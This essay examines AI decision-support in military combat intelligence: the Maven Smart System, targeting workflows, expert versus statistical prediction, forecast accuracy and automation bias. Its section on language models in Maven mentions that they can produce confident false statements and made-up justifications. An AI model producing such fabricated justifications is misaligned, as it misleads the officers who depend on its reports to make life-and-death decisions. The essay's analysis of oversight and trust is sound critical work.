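# Human judgement and algorithmic prediction in combat intelligence: oversight, trust and how sceptical leaders should be of AI

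## What do AI systems for combat intelligence do, and where do people decide?

Combat intelligence is what a military force knows or believes about its enemy and the ground it is fighting over. People alone used to collect and interpret it, but since the late 2010s several armed forces have given part of that work to software that learns patterns from data. This software finds vehicles in satellite pictures, sorts reports, estimates what an enemy may do next and proposes targets. Officers remain responsible for what happens with the output, so they must judge when to give it more or less weight than their own opinion.

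This software is usually called an AI decision-support system. It uses AI to gather, sort and interpret information and to suggest options, while a person makes the decision. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that decision support is older than AI. The older tools followed fixed rules. For example, a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time, and a navigator can check it on paper. A system that has learned from thousands of images can't be checked this way, and often nobody can trace how it got from the picture to the label. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps, and they keep it only because the rest of the literature does.

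### From a sensor to a strike

Militaries organise this work as a targeting cycle, the sequence of steps by which they find, check, approve, strike and assess targets. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the cycle into six phases:

1. the desired end state and the commander's objectives
2. target development and prioritisation
3. capabilities analysis, meaning which weapons or other means could do the job
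4. the commander's decision and the assignment of forces
5. mission planning and execution
6. assessment

*Integration and Synchronization of Joint Fires* (2018), a paper from the Pentagon's joint training staff (Joint Staff J7), defines a target as any entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force might act against. A target can be a bridge or a person, and the action can be a leaflet drop or a missile strike.

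Suppose a truck carrying a rocket launcher is parked under trees beside a road. A satellite photographs the spot, a drone films the same road an hour later, and an antenna picks up radio traffic nearby. This stage is called collection. In the next stage, fusion, software matches the three records by time and position and places them on one map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the US military's Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it. His estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

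A computer-vision model, software trained on labelled pictures to recognise objects, then draws a box around the truck and labels it a launcher. This step is called detection. An analyst accepts or rejects the label, which is the first human check on the machine's output. The staff or another model may also predict, for example, that the launcher will fire on a nearby base before dark. A person or a machine then makes a target nomination, which is a proposal to consider something for attack.

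Human staff then check whether the object is labelled correctly, whether striking it would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law allows it, whether it is on the no-strike list, and who lives nearby. An officer with the necessary authority approves or refuses the strike. If the officer approves, planners match the target to a weapon and a unit, and the unit strikes. Analysts use new sensor data to assess the damage, and their assessment informs the next round of targeting.

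How long this takes depends on the route. Planned US air strikes run on a 72-hour cycle (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). The target list closes 36 hours before the aircraft start flying, so the launcher has probably driven off by the time they take off. A separate process handles unexpected targets, but only a few aircraft stand by for it. Much of the delay comes from staffs coordinating with spreadsheets and slides. Copies fall out of date, and if one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from last night's version, the building can still get hit. Human procedures can therefore also kill the wrong people, and a shared, current database would remove some of that risk with or without AI.

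People decide at many points in this process. A commander sets objectives before any sensor collects data, an analyst checks the label, and other officers judge the nomination, the weapon and the result. But nobody reviews what the software passes over, which is unavoidable given the volume of data. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. If the model misses the launcher, no box appears, and later reviewers can't correct the error unless another source reveals the launcher.

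### Detections, forecasts and recommendations

Output from these systems can look much the same on a screen, as icons with numbers beside them, even when the icons represent different kinds of claims. "This is a launcher" is a detection, a claim about something that exists now. An analyst can check it against the original image, a second sensor or the previous day's image of the same place. When judging a detection, it matters most whether current conditions resemble those in the training data. For example, a model that learned to find tanks in European or winter scenes may fail in a desert (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. Classifiers can also attach high confidence to a wrong answer,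 so the confidence score that often comes with a label is a weaker guide than it seems.

"An attack is likely here this week" is a forecast about something no one can observe yet. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about human interactions, such as what the enemy will do. Predictions about the enemy are uncertain because accurate models are lacking, nobody observes intentions directly, data about war are scarce, and the enemy may be feeding the sensors false signs. CSET concludes that some of this uncertainty will never go away, however good the software gets.

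A commander therefore has to check a forecast mostly by looking at how often attacks followed earlier warnings and how often those warnings were false alarms. The commander also needs the base rate, which is how often the event occurs regardless of any warning. The same warning should carry different weight in a valley attacked every other week and in one attacked twice a year. Even this record can mislead. If a garrison doubles its guard after a warning and no attack comes, the warning may have been false, or the extra guards may have deterred the attackers.

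A recommendation such as "strike this first" can be bad advice even when every fact behind it is true, because it depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. Joint Staff J7 observed headquarters in which targeting staff received no clear guidance and developed the targets they themselves thought important, an effort the paper describes as futile. Software that ranks targets without the commander's current priorities would have the same fault and work faster. Checking a recommendation means asking what it optimises, which alternatives it left out and whether the objectives have changed since someone set the weights. It also means checking separately the detection (it is a launcher) and the forecast (it will fire soon) that such a recommendation usually contains, since either may be weak.

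### The Maven Smart System

Most of the public detail about such systems concerns one American platform, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 after Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo setting up a team to bring AI into military operations. Katrina Manson, who has written a history of the project, says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that Cukor wanted to get intelligence straight to the people running operations. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, then became the main contractor.

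Maven's first job is to combine drone video, satellite and radar imagery, signals intelligence, written reports and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. CSIS, citing Manson's book, reports that the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal.

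Computer vision models scan live video and satellite images and mark possible targets on the user's screen with a yellow box. A human analyst is supposed to validate these detections. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, an operator uses the same program to select a detected target, compare the aircraft or other assets that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The recommendation algorithm that CSIS describes ranks the means of attack for a target that the user has already chosen. This is a narrower task than ranking whom or what to attack, and the results are easier to check because people can look up fuel and distance.

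Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let an analyst ask questions in ordinary English, search and summarise uploaded documents, and look for patterns over time in the thousands of detections that computer vision produces. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that they also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and draft possible courses of action. These uses go beyond detection into forecasting and advice, which are the hardest to check. CSET warns that language models can produce confident but false statements and made-up justifications, and can make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture, but checking a fluent paragraph about enemy intentions means going back to the reports behind it, if the system shows which ones they were.

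The model inside a system can also change. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language functions until a dispute in 2026 over limits on its military use. The Pentagon then ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their products for the department. CSIS could not establish which company's model would replace it. What analysts had learned about the old model's weaknesses may not apply to the new one.

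Maven spread quickly. The XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters, first tested it in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that in May 2024 a five-year contract opened the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences.

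The number of Maven users rose from about 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a senior Pentagon official gives the last two figures and links the latest increase to the war with Iran. In October 2026 the Marine Corps announced access for all its commands, including reserves. Defense officials said the system handles about 6 million pages of text a day, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). This is good evidence that commanders want Maven but poor evidence of how often it is right, since a headquarters may adopt it for its map and message traffic and hardly use the detections.

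Other countries have built comparable systems. Israel's Gospel and Lavender help its forces produce targets, and journalists have documented their use in Gaza since October 2023. Ukraine's Delta pools intelligence from many sources for use in the war with Russia.

### Twenty people against two thousand

Nearly every account of Maven includes the claim that 20 people using it did work that took 2,000 in 2003. The comparison comes from Probasco, a researcher at CSET, who found that the smaller group could match the performance of the larger one. Her later paper with Mikolic-Torreira credits the analysis jointly to CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The 2,000 were the staff behind the time-critical targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American-led invasion of Iraq. That cell is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. The 20 were the targeting cell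 of the XVIII Airborne Corps in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that range from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

Probasco does not define "performance" where she makes the comparison, but the context suggests she means output and pace. The general who championed the project, Michael Kurilla, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, and Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. Probasco's research consisted of interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and a visit to one development exercise. These methods suited her subject, which was how a unit built its software, but not the measurement of error rates. The comparison does not include an error rate, so it doesn't show what share of the boxes contained launchers or how many launchers had no box drawn around them.

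The ratio also calls for caution because it compares an exercise with a war, and no civilians live next to the launchers on a practice range. Some of the savings also come from ordinary software rather than AI. Without Maven, staff collect the data, seek permission and match munitions by hand, and Army fire-support teams lack easy access to satellite data. With a digital workflow and a satellite feed, far fewer staff would be needed even without detection algorithms. It is unclear how much of the hundredfold reduction comes from machine learning.

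Later accounts use the claim that 20 people do the work of 2,000 more loosely. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use it as shorthand for gains they expect in ammunition supply and air planning, where nobody has yet built the system. CSIS fairly calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it also asserts that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour or quality of judgement, and gives no error rates to support this. The gains it reports for the two technologies are also gains in speed. They come from an unnamed official's estimate in Manson's book that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and language models a further five times. The saving in staff and time is probably real and large, but the 20-against-2,000 figure does not show whether the targets are better, worse or about the same.

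### Words for relying on a machine

Military policy relies heavily on the phrase "human in the loop", which means that the system cannot complete an action until a person approves it. The Army's version of Maven, for example, holds the launcher's fire order until an officer approves it, and only then passes it to the artillery's own command software. The phrase doesn't specify how carefully the person must check, so an officer who approves forty orders in a row without opening one image still counts as in the loop. Nadibaidze and colleagues worry about this case, in which people keep the final say but stop thinking critically about it.

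Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss what the system fails to flag. For example, an analyst might see a logging truck that the model has labelled "launcher" and confirm the label because the model is usually right. If the model marks nothing on the next image, she might move on after two seconds and miss a real launcher at the edge of the frame. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a variant in which whole staffs stop cross-checking reports because they assume the system has already done so.

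The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Suppose a warning tool caught eight of the last ten attacks on a base and the intelligence officer caught five, with the same number of false alarms each. The tool then gives one embarrassing false alarm, and the commander goes back to relying on the officer alone. Each time he sets aside the tool's warning, he makes an override, a human decision to reject or change what the system recommended. Overrides are meant to catch bad recommendations, but his are a mistake because he is relying on the source with the worse record.

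Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable a system is for a given task and conditions. An analyst with calibrated trust might quickly accept a model's launcher labels on clear desert images, where spot checks have found them reliable, but check every label herself on snow images, where the model has failed before. To do this, she needs separate records of the model's accuracy on desert and snow images.

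## When does a statistical prediction beat an experienced analyst or commander?

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical prediction since the 1950s, mostly in medicine and mental health. In clinical prediction, a trained person studies a case and gives an opinion. In statistical prediction, a formula combines a few recorded facts about the case in the same way every time. The formula can be very simple. To predict whether a student will finish a degree, it might just double their school marks and add their entrance test score.

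In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, for outcomes including academic success, relapse and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. In 2000 Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein describe both reviews in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They had spent their careers on opposite sides of this argument and wrote the paper to find out where they actually disagreed.

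Grove's count is less one-sided than its reputation suggests, since experts matched or beat the formula in 73 of the 136 studies, just over half. A tie still tends to favour the formula, which costs very little to run once built. But most of the studies came from clinical psychology and medicine, which are very different from war. How well the result applies to combat depends on why the formulas did better.

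### Why simple formulas often win

Much of the advantage comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The tests came from 861 patients whom other people had already diagnosed. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales and turned each clinician's weights into a formula. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

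This result is odd because each formula had copied its clinician's mistaken ideas about which scales matter. But it applied those ideas consistently, whereas people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. An intelligence officer who rates a district "high risk" on Monday and "moderate" on Thursday from identical reports loses accuracy through the same inconsistency.

Formulas can also weight the evidence better. Meehl thought that clinicians went wrong partly because they ignored base rates when discussing an individual patient. A formula fitted to hundreds of past cases accounts for the base rate, and it can pick up cues too weak for anyone to notice. If attacks in a district usually occur on 2 percent of days, but on 3 percent when a certain road is closed, no officer will spot the difference from memory, but a regression (a standard method for estimating how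 much weight each cue should get) might, given enough days of data.

According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas in these studies were often wrong, but less often than the clinicians. The formulas' advantage was greatest where every available cue was weak. The studies don't show clinicians missing strong, obvious cues that a formula picked up. People usually find such cues if they get enough practice and quick feedback.

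Kahneman met the problem while serving in the Israeli army in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do in combat. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure that he understood each new candidate. He named this the illusion of validity. People tend to be more confident when the evidence is consistent, but poor evidence can be very consistent. Three reports that trace back to one informant will agree with each other, and an analyst who doesn't know they share a source will be more confident than he should be.

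### How experienced commanders recognise a situation

Klein instead studied people who were good at their jobs. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting companies, who have to decide quickly and with poor information. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two.

Klein argues that a fire commander with ten or more years of experience recognises a familiar type of situation, which brings a plausible action to mind. He then imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work here. If it has a flaw he adjusts it, and if he can't fix it he moves on to the next most plausible action. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. Researchers have since found the same pattern in military command and control and among managers of offshore oil installations.

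Experts often can't say what they are responding to. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers drew out the cues by asking them in detail about particular cases. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, so a formula built from the published signs would have missed them.

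The two research traditions also judge experts by different standards, since Klein's compares them with their peers and Meehl's compares them with the best available formula. A brigade's intelligence officer can therefore be the best analyst her colleagues have worked with and still make less accurate predictions than a formula on some questions.

Kahneman and Klein ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an intuition. First, the environment has to be regular, with stable links between cues a person could observe and what happens next. Second, the person needs a real chance to learn those links through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. If either condition fails, a strong hunch deserves little trust, however senior the person who has it.

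People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he spread the disease because he didn't wash his hands between patients. A company commander could make a similar mistake if he sends heavy patrols into a neighbourhood he distrusts, the patrols provoke shooting, and he concludes that he was right about the neighbourhood.

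### Which combat tasks meet these conditions?

Kahneman and Klein list warfare, along with poker, as an activity regular enough for skill to develop even though any single decision may turn out badly. That seems too broad for combat intelligence, whose tasks differ so much that it makes more sense to look at them one by one. Kahneman and Klein themselves note that skill varies between tasks in other professions. Auditors, for instance, are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at detecting fraud.

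An algorithm should predict better than a person when physics decides the outcome. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorts military decisions by whether the outcome is certain, has known odds or has no reliable odds. He puts shell trajectories and route planning over known terrain in the certain group. The Excalibur guided artillery shell, for example, typically lands within two metres of its aim point. Kahneman and Klein add that algorithms do better in very predictable settings partly because people's attention lapses. Analysts face this problem when they watch eight hours of video of an empty road.

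Both people and machines can learn to recognise objects in pictures. A rocket launcher has a recognisable shape, the image stays still, and a later photograph or a ground patrol can show who was right. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether experience had produced real expertise, and he placed photo interpreters among those where it had. The same conditions make it possible to train a model. Ogîgău-Neamțiu puts the accuracy of Project Maven's software above 90 percent in good conditions, but doesn't define accuracy. The model probably deserves more weight for routine images in bulk, and the interpreter for camouflage or an unfamiliar vehicle. A unit can check this with its own pictures.

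A patrol leader's sense that something is wrong in a street she walks every day also deserves respect. Shops shut at ten in the morning can be a strong cue, and she learns within the hour whether it meant anything. A model would rarely have this data, since nobody records which shops are open. But her advantage depends on time in the place. In her first week, or after her unit moves to another province, her hunches are based on what was normal somewhere else.

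Forecasting whether a district will see an attack this week looks much more like the tasks in Meehl's studies. The cues are weak, attacks are rare, and feedback is unclear. Ogîgău-Neamțiu notes that militaries have used statistical systems to forecast where insurgents will place roadside bombs. A formula could well beat an experienced officer at this, but only if a force can meet the requirements that Kahneman and Klein set out. It must be confident that it has chosen suitable variables, measure the outcome reliably, and have a body of similar past cases. The benefit must justify the cost of building the system. Conditions must also be unlikely to change so much that the formula goes out of date, which is the hardest requirement to meet in war.

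Neither a statistical model nor an experienced analyst is much help with a question like "will they open a second front this autumn?" There are few comparable cases to train a model on, and an analyst may see only a handful of such decisions in a career. Shanteau classed intelligence analysts among the experts who tend to perform poorly, along with stockbrokers and court judges. CSET nevertheless suggests that traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable than AI where combat data are scarce, because analysts can understand the context better. That is a plausible reason to prefer the analyst to the model, but it isn't evidence that the analyst is usually right.

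### An enemy who adapts

The usual objection to statistical prediction in war is that the enemy can also recognise the pattern and change it. Ogîgău-Neamțiu argues that machine learning assumes the future will resemble the training data, and that a capable opponent deliberately breaks this assumption. If a model has learned that bombs are hidden in the drainage pipes under roads, the bomb makers can switch to garden walls, and the model will keep marking pipes with the same confidence.

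Enemy adaptation is a serious problem for statistical predictions, but it affects people too. An officer who has spent a year finding bombs in pipes has also learned from old data. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel had unexpectedly lost some of its heat shielding. The firefighters had real experience, but it came from buildings that behaved differently. Adaptation therefore makes both the statistical prediction and the officer's judgement less useful, and a commander has to ask which will recover faster.

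An officer has some advantages over a model when an old pattern breaks. She can change her mind overnight because of one captured bomb maker, while a model may need dozens of new cases or a new kind of input. Kahneman and Klein also count recognising an abnormal situation as a mark of real expertise. But experts who notice that the old pattern has broken may still fail to predict the new one, which is harder.

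Adding a person doesn't always help when a model is given unfamiliar cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, cites 2021 experiments in which Liu and colleagues gave human-AI teams examples unlike those the AI had trained on. Across three tasks, the teams did no better than the AI alone. These were not military tasks, and trained officers might do better. Still, a force that keeps a person in the loop to handle surprises should include them in its exercises and count how often the person catches them.

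Simulation can supply training cases that real war doesn't, but what a system learns from them may not work in real combat. Software from the company Heron Systems beat human opposition in simulated F-16 dogfights, using tactics that pilots had not thought of. Ogîgău-Neamțiu warns that such tactics may depend on perfect sensor information, which no real aircraft has.

### How accurate are intelligence analysts?

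Shanteau may have judged at least some analysts too harshly. Intelligence agencies seldom check the accuracy of their forecasts, so for a long time there was little evidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined almost seven years of reports from the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The division's 15 analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the division checked the forecasts against what had happened.

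Of the 1,514 analysts' forecasts that Mandel and Barnes studied, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. Senior analysts separated events from non-events better than junior ones. The analysts were also too cautious, as events they rated likely happened more often than they had forecast. Moving the forecasts further from 50 percent, for instance from 75 percent to 90, cut the average gap between forecast and outcome from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes sensibly advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying this correction.

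The Canadian analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. The Brier score, the standard measure for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

That impressive result held up fairly well when Mandel and Barnes added back the cases they had excluded. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to judge clearly, and including them raised the score to 0.090. Adding the forecasts without numbers, and treating each as 50 percent, gave 0.097. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study, examined 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports, of which 2,013 used words such as "likely" that the researchers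 could translate into numbers. The forecasts were again very good but too cautious, and the study did not support the suspicion that the analysts had simply faced easy topics.

The 94 percent may still not apply to an officer's warning of an attack tonight. Managers reviewed these forecasts, and colleagues and other officials often commented on them, so the figure reflects the work of an organisation with time to think. Few of the forecasts were about rare events, either. The variance that Mandel and Barnes report implies that either about 40 or about 60 percent of the forecast statements came true. If attacks happened on 2 percent of days, someone who answered "2 percent" every day would get a Brier score of about 0.02. That is much better than the Canadians' score, but such forecasts would not help a commander decide when to double the guard.

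The study of Canadian analysts had no algorithm answering the same questions, so it can't show whether one would have beaten them. In Philip Tetlock's 2005 research, statistical models clearly beat even the best political experts. The best experts explained about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes and the Canadian analysts explained 76 percent, but the two groups answered different questions.

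Forecasting tournaments solve that problem by giving everyone the same questions. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, Tetlock (2015) reports on one in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others, and the better forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics and be more open-minded. Training in probability helped, and so did working in teams that shared information and argued about their reasons. An intelligence staff can select for these traits and teach these practices with or without new software.

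Comparing methods is difficult even when they answer the same questions. Researchers concluded in 2018 that a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, where analysts bet on outcomes, was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. The reports gave few numbers, so readers had to estimate the probability each one implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that these readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market, and marginally more accurate than it after they had read the reports. The original comparison may therefore have measured the vagueness of the reports more than the accuracy of the analysts' predictions.

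Language models now compete on forecasting questions of this kind too. In public comparisons during 2025, the best human forecasters were still ahead of the best models, but the gap was closing, and these rankings can go out of date within months. For a commander, the ranking matters less than the differences between tournaments and intelligence work. Tournament organisers write questions with clear answers and deadlines, whereas an intelligence officer often has to work out what to ask. Entrants in public tournaments mostly use open sources, and no enemy is planting false signs to mislead them specifically. Scores also average over many questions, so a forecaster who fails to predict an attack that destroys a base can still finish near the top.

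### Why "70 percent accurate" tells a commander little

Rare events cause a further problem. Suppose a tool watches several districts for a total of 1,000 district-days (one district on one day). Attacks happen on 2 percent of them, which makes 20 attacks and 980 quiet days. The tool catches 70 percent of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the quiet days.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
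|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 14 | 98 | 112 |
| No warning | 6 | 882 | 888 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool gives 112 warnings, and 14 of them, or one in eight, are correct. There are 49 quiet days for every attack, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces many more false warnings than true ones.

A salesman could call this tool "70 percent accurate" because it catches 70 percent of attacks. He could also call it 89.6 percent accurate, since it is right on 896 of the 1,000 days. A broken tool that never gave a warning would be right on 980 days and so 98 percent accurate. To know what a warning means, a commander needs the catch rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate. The calculation is:

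share of warnings that are right = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, this is 0.014 ÷ (0.014 + 0.098), or 0.125.

The formula also shows how much the base rate matters. In a valley with an attack every other week, or on about 7 percent of days, 35 percent of the tool's warnings would be right, compared with about 4 percent in a valley with two attacks a year. This assumes that the catch and false alarm rates are the same in both valleys, which they may not be.

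Warnings can be useful even if only one in eight is correct. The chance of an attack is 12.5 percent on a day with a warning and 0.7 percent on a day without one. If the commander has enough troops to double the guard on 112 days, doubling it on the days with warnings puts extra guards in place for 14 of the 20 attacks. Choosing the days at random would cover about two. Whether it is worth responding to eight alerts to be ready for one attack depends on the burden of each alert and the harm an attack would do. A sensible commander might double the guard in response to such a warning but would never order a strike.

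Comparing the tool with a human expert can also mislead. An intelligence officer who watched the same districts might catch 10 of the 20 attacks and give 20 false alarms. Her warnings are right a third of the time, so she looks more reliable than the tool. But she may be no better at predicting attacks than the tool, and may warn only when she is fairly sure. If the staff set the tool to warn only at higher scores, it too would miss more attacks and give fewer false alarms. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found the same problem in medicine. Differences between the rules and the doctors probably came from different thresholds for calling a patient ill, and which method is preferable depends on the benefits of correct diagnoses and the harm of false ones. A fair test would set the tool to give as many false alarms as the officer and then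 count the attacks each of them caught.

Even then, the catch rate will be uncertain. Fourteen catches out of 20 is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true catch rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. The range is this wide because only the 20 attacks count towards the catch rate, even in a trial of a thousand district-days.

### Does a human with an AI do better than either alone?

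An officer can also combine the tool's warning with what she knows before she decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than the people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

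Vaccaro and colleagues express the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which makes results on different scales comparable. The human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.23, a small effect.

The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, with a gain of 0.46, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. One research team in the collection ran the same experiment with different tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55 percent for people alone and 69 percent for people with the AI's advice. The AI was also right 73 percent of the time at identifying birds, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone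 and 90 percent with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the result depended on whether people knew when to follow the AI, since a person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. Someone who is good at identifying birds can tell when the AI has got one wrong, but someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't judge the AI's advice, and so overrules good advice about as readily as bad. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the data, and it suggests that a human check adds least where the AI most outperforms people. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which counts against expecting those features to fix the problem.

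Most of the experiments also involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as a targeting staff does. In these, the combinations scored 0.27 lower than the better partner. In tasks such as writing or making images, they seemed to gain, but the gain was too uncertain to rule out chance.

Later work has mostly confirmed the overall result. *Confirmation bias* notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro's team looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that designs were improving. However, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same research group, again found that combinations did worse than the better partner alone, this time by 0.35. They still beat people alone, by 0.53. The comparison with people alone rests on 1,955 results, and the one with the better partner on only 171, because few studies test the AI by itself.

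*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that research of this kind neglects human learning and so understates what combinations of people and AI could achieve. People can hardly learn when to trust an AI without finding out how its earlier answers turned out. Kahneman and Klein's feedback condition therefore applies to judging the AI as well as judging the battlefield. The objection seems fair, but in combat it is often impossible to establish the outcomes that would teach an officer when to override a warning.

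These results do not justify removing the officer. The experiments used students, doctors and paid online workers, and usually measured average accuracy. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents a few catastrophic errors, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. Where law or policy requires a human decision anyway, the relevant comparison is between people with AI and people alone, and there the AI helps. The advice to use the better partner alone also works only for someone who knows which partner is better, and many headquarters have no records that would show it.

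Letting a person edit the machine's answer is only one way to combine the two. A staff can divide the work beforehand, so that software searches the routine images while analysts take the unusual ones. Only 3 of Vaccaro's 106 experiments tried a fixed division like this, and their average result was positive but far too uncertain to rely on. An officer can also write down her own probability before she sees the tool's, and a formula can then combine the two numbers. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, gains over either the person or the machine alone are well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically. This method would also give the headquarters a dated record of both forecasts to compare later with what the enemy did.

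## Do soldiers and officers trust AI too much or too little?

An officer who has written down her own forecast and then sees an AI tool's must decide how far to revise hers towards it. People sometimes revise too much and sometimes too little. Few experiments on this have used soldiers or officers. Those few suggest that military people resist wrong advice fairly well, at least in a survey, but there is much less evidence that they accept good advice.

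### Why people stop checking a machine

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues simulated an engine fire for pilots and gave them an automated checklist with instructions to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of the pilots shut it down, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. A quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx recount the study in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026).

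These pilots made an error of commission, meaning they acted on a wrong cue. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an aircraft on autopilot drifts from its planned altitude, no alarm sounds, and the pilot doesn't compare the altimeter with the flight plan.

Mosier and her colleague Linda Skitka explain both errors as a way of saving effort, in which people rely on the machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, instead of checking the evidence themselves. Other researchers put more weight on overtrust, the belief that the machine is more capable than it is. Jovchevski and colleagues think both happen and should be distinguished. One pilot never looks at the engine instruments, while another looks, sees that the checklist must be wrong, and follows it anyway because he assumes the computer is more reliable than he is. Making the instruments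 more prominent might help the first pilot but would do little for the second.

How hard it is to check a recommendation also matters. Skitka and her colleagues found that when people could easily get the information that contradicted a wrong recommendation, their beliefs about computers strongly predicted whether they followed it. When the information was harder to get, the researchers thought attention and effort mattered much more.

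The effort of checking also helps explain why people miss errors made by a system that is usually right. Suppose a check takes ten minutes. If the model gets one label in five wrong, the analyst finds an error for every 50 minutes of checking. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, she spends nearly 17 hours for each error she finds, and almost every check turns out to be unnecessary. Skipping some checks is sensible when little depends on the label. But a strike on the wrong truck is far worse than 17 hours of extra work, so skipping checks before a strike would be automation bias.

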